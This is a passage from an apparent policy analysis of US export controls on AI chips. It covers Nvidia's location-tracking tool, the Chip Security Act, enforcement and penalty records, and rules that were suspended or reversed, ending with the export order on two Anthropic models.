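Nvidia already has a tool that can report a chip's location. In December 2025, it announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, mainly to track power use, temperature and faults. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program on the computer that hosts the chips to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The program is free and cannot change the chips' settings, and customers can inspect its source code. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location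 from communication delays and other measurements.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to check sites after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, while Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported at least 136,000.

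Nvidia can check whether a neocloud has met the requirement before selling it more chips, and it can stop supplying a customer without going to court. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers who ignore it. The requirement covers only neoclouds, so a front company that claims to be buying servers for its own use may not have to install anything.

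The tool is weaker than the 5G design against a dishonest owner, because it runs on the owner's computer. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, the operator can disable or remove it. Nvidia would at least notice if a known customer's chips stopped reporting. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool also does an "attestation", a cryptographic check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The tool runs on the older Hopper generation too, but without this check. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which made up most of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

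Nvidia's two technical descriptions of the tool give no error rate for location and no results from tests against deliberate evasion. For now, the tool is best seen as a way for cooperative customers to keep an inventory that officials can audit.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia has argued that extra controls would make its chips less secure. In August 2025, after some policymakers suggested building in remote off-switches, the company said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. It reasoned that hackers could also use any secret way into a chip. This is a strong argument against an off-switch but a weaker one against timing checks, which only require the chip to identify itself and answer a message. The objection applies more to the 5G design, whose lock stops the chip whenever checks fail, so someone who jammed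 the radio could shut down a data centre that was following the rules.

Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company or government. Nvidia appealed to that concern when it said "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). Customers may dislike even a tool that isn't secret, one that they install themselves and whose source code is public, and they might see a Chinese supplier as safer. Ansari thinks the political objection is strongest for remote disabling, because many governments would not accept a foreign power being able to turn off their computers.

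Privacy depends on how much the system collects. A timing check needs the chip's identity and response time, which reveal nothing about the customer's data or models. Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily each chip is used and its power consumption, and a competitor could learn something about a company's business from those records. Regulators could reasonably ask only for the chip's location.

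Chips already sold are harder to check. A firmware update could add timing to some of them, but only if their owners install it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to. A design that needs a radio in the package can cover only future products. Ansari cites an estimate that another kind of built-in control, which measures how much computing a chip does, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Location checks will therefore do little about the chips already in China, though their effect should grow as those chips age.

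The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Both statements could be true, since a company may be able to build a system that nobody has tested against smugglers. But since Nvidia began requiring its own location tool, it has been hard to argue that all location checks are infeasible.

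In October 2026, Nvidia also told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate contradicts this, since it has smuggled chips supplying about a third of the computing power inside China, but it includes a large allowance for undetected smuggling.

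### Location does not identify the user

A timing check on a chip in Johor gives the same result whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI company is renting it. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to S&P Global, as cited by The Korea Times, and every chip in those data centres could pass a location test.

To find out who is using a chip, officials need the operator's contracts, payment records and usage logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer receives, which an operator can calculate as:

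total operations = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

For example, a customer who rents 100 H100s for 30 days and uses 40% of their 16-bit speed performs about 10²³ operations. Auditors could compare this figure with the bills. Operators would also have to share information, in case a customer split the work among several of them.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The version it approved gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, provide a reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone to a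 prohibited destination.

The bill does not require timing. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections or, according to Infobae, sworn statements from companies. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random and would give companies time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal background, but the Super Micro indictment supports the point. If the department chose scheduled visits and sworn statements, it would mostly be using methods the defendants in that case allegedly defeated.

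The bill also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This probably rules out 5G CATS, at least at first, but would allow timing if officials accept that the existing software is good enough. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that a signal from the chip was also the cheapest option.

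The duty also applies only to exports. Alan Hsu told Lenovo that his first order was for a customer in the United States, so the duty would not have applied to that sale. Chip makers could address this by building the mechanism into every chip, but someone would still have to notice when a chip sold in Texas stopped responding.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and people familiar with the talks said the text had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House could still seek changes to this one.

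The bill would only help officials locate chips, not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would revive the argument about kill switches.

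## What enforcement records show

Until chips report their own location, the controls depend mainly on investigators, prosecutors and the threat of penalties. The US government presents this work as a success. In their joint statement on Megaspeed in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the departments also claimed an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden administration.

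### Who the 17 defendants are

The departments were probably counting cases that were already public. The six US cases described earlier, from Operation Gatekeeper to Earthmade, involve 16 named people and one company, Alan Hsu's Hao Global. Together they match the departments' count of 17. Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers make up most of the "billions". The total includes both convictions and untested accusations. By November, Hsu, Hao Global and Willy Sun had pleaded guilty, and a court had sentenced a fourth defendant, probably from the Los Angeles case.

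AI chips are also a small part of export enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 162 indictments for all kinds of export crime in 2025, up from 112 in 2024. The chip cases that became public that year had ten defendants, so they can account for at most a fifth of the increase.

The same report lists 63 of the 65 criminal convictions from BIS investigations in the 2025 financial year, which ended that September. A court has sealed the other two. None of the 63 entries mentions an AI chip, partly because Hsu pleaded guilty ten days after the year ended. Twenty-eight concern guns, ammunition or gun parts, mostly bound for Mexico and the Caribbean.

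### What the penalties were for

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026. Two companies account for at least four fifths of that total, and neither case was about AI chips.

Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, shipped $126 million of it through a South Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In February 2026 BIS announced a civil penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed.

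Cadence Design Systems sells chip-design software and hardware. It supplied about $45 million of technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and used the alias "Central South CAD Center". Cadence pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 it agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million, half of it suspended until the company paid its criminal penalty. The court also imposed a criminal fine of $78.5 million. The civil penalty, the criminal fine and the Applied Materials penalty add up to slightly more than $420 million, so the total may include almost nothing else.

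Both cases matter for China's ability to make its own chips. But they don't show how well BIS is stopping the trade in Nvidia chips, because they involved different products, sellers and methods.

The official figures for the 2025 financial year depend just as heavily on a few cases.

| Type of sanction | Total | Largest single amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $108.1 million | Cadence, $95.3 million | 88% |
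| Criminal fines | $84.0 million | Cadence, $78.5 million | 93% |
| Forfeitures | $81.5 million | John Walker, helicopter-parts case, $70.2 million | 86% |

The eighteen-fold increase compares about $324 million in penalties in 2025 with about $16 million in 2024. The 2024 figure covers only the last full year of the Biden administration, when penalties were unusually low. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, still the agency's largest stand-alone penalty. Most of the increase disappears when 2025 is compared with 2023 instead.

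The pattern continued into the next financial year, when BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The law firm calls this a record pace. Applied Materials accounts for about 98% of the total.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS had a budget of $235 million in the 2026 financial year, and its enforcement unit had $122 million of that and 299 positions. The $2.5 billion that Company-1 allegedly spent on Super Micro servers is about 20 times the unit's annual budget, and the unit also has to police guns, aircraft parts and everything else under the EAR. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) called its enforcement resources "spread too thin" and said officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

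The shortage is worst abroad, where most of the alleged diversion took place. BIS has 25 export control officers overseas. In the 2025 financial year, they did about 88% of the agency's 1,840 end-use checks, which covered 73 countries. If there were 25 officers that year too, they averaged about 65 checks each. Individual officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have none, according to a proposed amendment posted on the House Rules Committee's website (June 2026). An officer with that workload would struggle to make the repeat visits that could catch diversion.

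For 2027 the administration asked for $301 million and 669 positions in the enforcement unit, and for 65 officers abroad. Congress may provide most of the money. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would give BIS as a whole $414.2 million of the $450 million requested.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would bring in fines worth three to ten times their cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the unit's funding for the 2025 financial year as $87 million. The unit's cases that year led to about $279 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution, but this seems to support Lutnick's estimate only because of Cadence and the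 helicopter-parts case. Without those two cases, the total falls to about $30 million, a third of the unit's funding.

Lutnick's argument could also lead BIS to pursue the wrong cases. A large company with a compliance department can pay $252 million, but a shell company in Houston usually has little left to seize. An agency that needed to show a profit would tend to choose the large company, even if the shell company was sending H100s to Shenzhen.

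### The critics' figures

In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused BIS of failing to do its job (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that the agency had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, and cited reports that it had refused to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. BIS made 463 additions in 2022, 465 in 2023 and, by its own count, 142 in 2025.

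This is the strongest part of her case, because smugglers can register a new company in days, and a list that nobody updates for nine months stops fewer of them each month. A listing is also much quicker than a prosecution. In November, about a week before BIS listed Megaspeed, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

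Warren's point about staff is weaker. The loss of roughly 20% of employees that she cited is for the whole Commerce Department, which includes the weather service and the census. The enforcement unit's funding rose by 40% between 2025 and 2026.

Each side also chose the base year that suited its argument about licence processing times. BIS reports that it took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, about the same as the 60 days in 2024. Warren compares the 62 days with 38 in 2023. Both comparisons are accurate. The delays mostly affect companies that apply for licences, so they are weak evidence about smuggling, though a long wait for a lawful sale gives buyers another reason to try a dealer.

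Honest exporters also complain that they get less help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. If companies break complicated rules because nobody explains them, penalties will rise even if smuggling does not change.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to companies there. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. The servers went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Reuters reported that the case involved $390 million of transactions.

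In prosecutions like the Keelung case, prosecutors only have to prove that someone lied. Such prosecutions fail if the buyer told the seller the truth or if the evidence is in another country. NDTV Profit reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it had repeatedly tried to work with the American authorities on the Megaspeed inquiry but received little response. Singapore returned Alice Huang's passport in February 2026, and she is now in Beijing.

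Malaysia went further in July 2025 and began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Anyone planning such a shipment must tell the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The rule makes an undeclared shipment an offence under Malaysian law, so customs officers there can act without applying American rules. It does not affect chips that stay in Malaysia, including those rented to Chinese customers.

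Taiwan plans to align its export controls with US controls after years of pressure from Washington. This would matter more than a similar change elsewhere because most of Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan. Until then, penalties there are lighter. The Nvidia manager in the Keelung case faces at most five years in prison, while conspiring to violate export controls in the United States carries up to 20.

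### China's own limits

China has tried to reduce its companies' dependence on Nvidia while the United States has restricted supply. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

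These limits could reduce smuggling by shrinking demand for foreign chips, or increase it if companies that cannot openly buy Nvidia's weaker chips turn to dealers for the stronger ones. The limits are not a complete ban. Legis1 reports that the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping legally to China came at a congressional hearing in July 2026.

The Chinese government objects to the American controls in principle, so American investigators cannot expect much help from it in finding the chips' final users. Its embassy in Washington told Gerut that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls.

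### Nvidia as a witness

By early December 2026, US prosecutors had sent Nvidia several subpoenas. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that the subpoenas concern the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, and that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had no reason to call it "anything but a good corporate citizen". Nvidia could become a target if the documents implicate it, but nothing public suggests that it has.

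After hearing Jensen Huang behind closed doors on 1 December, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "wilful blindness" to security concerns. Deliberate avoidance of the facts, if proved, could count as "knowledge" under the EAR. Huang had told lawmakers that Nvidia obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That does not establish how thoroughly the company checked for diversion.

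The criticism of Nvidia's earlier checks centres on customers who bought more hardware than they had room for. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that the manager in the Keelung case helped get approval for 130 servers for a local company that lacked the data-centre space and money for them, and that he hid that a Chinese organisation was paying. Nvidia disputes the charges. When Bloomberg asked about buyers without enough space, Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, "not a 'red flag' to be feared".

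Nvidia has a point, because a new cloud company often has to order chips before its building is finished, and refusing all such customers would protect established ones. But Nvidia could respond to a warning sign without refusing the sale. It could ask where the money came from, or deliver the servers in stages as the building and its power supply became ready. Neither step would harm an honest start-up much.

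Nvidia's search for Megaspeed's chips shows how limited its audits were. Nvidia initially could not account for about 50,000 of them, then told Bloomberg that it had found them in separate warehouses. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is too high, because Epoch assumed that some of those chips probably went to China. But Nvidia would not say how many servers it saw or when they were installed, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

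Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, called Kessler about Alice Huang's detention in Singapore, and that the call ultimately led BIS to pause its investigation and leave the matter to the Justice Department. Companies often speak to their regulators, and Nvidia has said that Teter did not then know of Jensen Huang's affair with her. But BIS normally keeps working on such cases alongside prosecutors, so if the account is accurate, Nvidia's call changed the course of an investigation into one of its own customers.

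Nvidia has since become stricter. It has halted shipments to several Southeast Asian countries, created new compliance posts, and made its location tool compulsory for neoclouds abroad. A halt works faster than any prosecution and needs no proof, but it also stops deliveries to honest customers and lasts only as long as Nvidia wants. How much the new posts help depends on whether compliance staff can refuse a large order without being overruled, which Super Micro's staff allegedly could not.

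### Do penalties deter smugglers?

Kessler told Congress that companies used to see export penalties as a cost of doing business and that this had "changed dramatically". He cited the rise in penalties as evidence, but larger fines from BIS don't show that companies now view them differently.

In February 2026, BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

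A rough calculation shows what he may have had in mind. The dealer in Epoch AI's research who sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million made a gross profit of $50 million. If the dealer were within reach of US law, the largest civil fine would be $360 million. Ignoring other costs and any prison sentence, the deal would be profitable on average if the chance of having to pay that fine was below about 14%. The threat of a fine is serious for Applied Materials because a company with factories and shareholders cannot easily avoid paying, whereas the owners of a front company can close it and register another.

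Prison is the more serious threat to such people, but the sentences so far have been short. The one known prison term in the AI chip cases is a year and a day. In February 2025 a court sentenced Lin Chen to four months in prison and a $5,000 fine for an offence involving chipmaking equipment for a listed Chinese company. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, and American police cannot reach most of the people who organise or pay for this trade.

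Messages in the court files suggest that some defendants, including Liaw, understood the risk and carried on. Stanley Yi Zheng underestimated it, telling his partner that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors the grey market in chips, gave Gerut a simpler explanation, saying "the money is just too good".

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who quit smuggling after reading about an arrest don't appear in indictments. There is some evidence that fear of the rules makes sellers careful. In October 2023, Zheng's partners allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance controls stopped the deal. The recent fines can't explain that caution, because they came much later.

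Delay also weakens deterrence. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years and that current ones may not lead to charges for several years. Prosecutors generally have five years from the offence to bring charges, so in October 2027 they will start to run out of time on the earliest shipments made after the October 2022 controls. Peters supports extending the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. That would help with old cases, but the prospect of an indictment in 2034 may do little to deter a smuggler who expects to make millions this year.

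### Why more prosecutions may not mean more smuggling

The main difficulty with enforcement records is that a billion-dollar case may be a sign of progress or may only show how much got through. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, makes this point in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*.

The number of cases depends on both how many schemes exist and what share of them investigators find. Suppose investigators find 10 out of 100 schemes one year and 20 schemes the next. Smuggling may have doubled to 200 schemes while they still found 10%, stayed at 100 while they found 20%, or fallen to 50 while they found 40%.

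BIS's hiring plans will make the count even harder to interpret. Easterling (2026) notes in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* that the agency expects more major cases if it gets the requested funding. Since its officials already have more leads than they can follow, another 290 agents should produce more prosecutions even if smuggling falls.

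Random inspections would provide better evidence. Each year, BIS could choose 400 AI servers at random from export records, check whether they were still where they should be, and publish the result. If 20 were missing, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. Using the same method each year would make the results comparable. BIS's annual report gives the number of end-use checks but not how many customers failed them. Officers presumably check suspicious customers first, so the failure rate would overstate overall diversion even if BIS published it.

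Prices in China would help explain a change in enforcement records. If enforcement is making chips harder to smuggle, dealers should sell fewer of them at a higher mark-up. If Chinese demand is growing, both sales and the mark-up should rise. Legal H200 sales and China's own limits should push both down. Researchers already collect some prices, but they would need regular prices for the same chip in similar quantities, and a measure of how many chips dealers sold.

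The government could also publish the year of each alleged shipment and how investigators found it. Many of the charges announced in 2026 would then count towards smuggling in 2023 or 2024, when the alleged shipments took place. A growing share of cases from routine checks rather than insider tips would suggest that detection had improved.

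## Export controls that were suspended or withdrawn

Enforcement figures are also hard to compare over time because the rules keep changing. Since January 2025, the US government has suspended one major control as part of a trade truce and declined to enforce another. It has also allowed sales of chips it had previously blocked, and withdrawn an order on two AI models after 18 days.

### The Affiliates Rule

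BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, which US rules have traditionally treated as separate parties. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of 50% or more. If one listed company owns 30% of a distributor in Dubai and another owns 20%, the rule covers the distributor (National Law Review, 2026).

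The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a trading firm, the rule covers the trading firm, even though the listed company's indirect share of it is only 30%. The holding company is itself a covered affiliate, so its whole 50% stake counts.

The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a listed party could appoint most of a company's directors and still keep it outside the rule by holding 49% of the shares. The rule would have simplified the Megaspeed listing, because BIS could have covered Megaspeed just by listing its parent, Swiftdata. But it would do little about a front company that a smuggler registers in a friend's name. It also excludes companies in the United States, whoever owns them.

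Sellers would have to find out who owns each foreign customer, because the government's screening list contains only names. If a seller knows that a listed party has a stake but cannot establish its size, BIS treats this as a warning sign called Red Flag 29. The seller must then resolve the doubt, get a licence or find an exception that applies.

The US rule that expanded end-user controls to affiliates was in force for six weeks. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures, and the United States suspended its rule for one year from 10 November. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*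 (2026), issued on 9 November, keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

China extended another suspension at the same time. In April 2025 it had banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ban will stay suspended for two more months from 10 November, though Chinese exporters must still apply for licences. Other disputes continued despite the truce. A week later BIS issued its rule on remote access, and China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

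The Affiliates Rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. Lawyers are telling exporters to prepare, but they disagree about what applies until then. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. That is doubtful, because BIS also suspended the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains the red flags. A careful seller would still ask about a buyer's owners, because the older rules on "knowledge" still apply.

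The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials worry about trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue, partly because the United States used to refuse China's attempts to negotiate on those terms. The suspension made it more important for BIS to list subsidiaries by name. But the pause in new listings that Elizabeth Warren criticised was the longest since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as cited by S&P Global (2026).

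### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Nineteen low-risk destinations could generally buy advanced chips freely, and 25 embargoed ones, including China, could buy practically none. All other countries could buy up to a limit.

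The rule also covered the "weights" of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run a copy of the model. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), BIS would have presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese AI developers led to an unlawful export of these weights. This would have restricted chip rentals almost two years before BIS restricted them directly.

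Chipmakers and many of the countries in the middle group objected, arguing that buyers who could not rely on American supplies would turn to China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not rely on those supplies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission complained that the rule gave many EU members second-tier status. Some AI companies supported the rule.

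In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. An early draft would have given fast approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required buyers with 200,000 or more in one country to invest in American AI infrastructure. The government withdrew that draft in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in its rule on remote access, and noted there that the old rule "has never been enforced".

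Nobody can therefore say how well the country limits would have worked. But the announcement of the Diffusion Rule may have brought some of the smuggling forward, even though the rule never applied. The restrictions that Wally Liaw was hurrying to beat in the Super Micro case were almost certainly those in the rule, and prosecutors date $510 million of the alleged shipments to the weeks around its deadline.

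### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limits. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). It also restricted AMD's MI308.

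BIS can require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction, without changing its general rules, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS does not have to publish it. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The government told Nvidia that the H20 requirement would last "for the indefinite future", but it allowed sales again after about three months. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes his letter, in which he cited reports that Tencent had trained a model on H20s. The training probably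 needed enough computing power to meet the American definition of a supercomputer. If he was right, the reason for the April restriction still applied when the government lifted it.

Moolenaar proposed setting the limit just above the best chip that China can mass-produce, instead of at a fixed level of performance. American companies could then compete with Huawei without selling China anything far better than it already had. But officials would have to estimate Chinese production correctly and keep revising the limit, even though chip designers need to know it years in advance.

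In December 2025 President Trump went much further, saying he would allow sales of the H200, whose total processing performance is almost seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then opened the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

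Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these shipments. They could not exceed half the quantity Nvidia sold for use in the United States, or reduce the production capacity available to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, they had to be imported for testing. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States. The government probably took its share as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

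In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them. Of the approved chips, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, doubted that the department had seriously reviewed the security risk. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions.

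| Stage | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million chips |
| Approved in the same period | 879,000 chips |
| Reportedly held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Licensed sales by Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

Far fewer chips arrived than the approvals allowed. Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May 2026, and Kessler said in July that only a few had shipped. If each chip sold for the $22,500 that Alan Hsu paid per H100, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would represent about 107,000 chips. The real number is probably lower because H200s usually cost more.

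The Hong Kong figure, from Reuters, is hard to reconcile with those sales. At Hsu's price, 600,000 chips would be worth $13.5 billion, more than five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either most of the chips had not yet been sold, or the figure is too high.

Beijing caused much of the shortfall by withholding permission for large imports, although several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* puts the lost business at about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The company was also under heavy political pressure over Megaspeed, so it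 had little to gain by continuing.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most unusual reversal involved software. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests, especially about cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

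On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and would last until BIS sent another letter. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

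HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user. The second is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this provision before.

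Neither power clearly covers the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the military-intelligence section concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian nurse. The 2018 Act also sets out a consultation and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

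### Is using a model an export?

The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions. But it applies only to the "release" of technology or source code, and it is unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as a release.

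Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control. The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so restricting them would affect only the foreign staff who work with them directly. This might exclude some of the people needed to fix whatever worried the government.

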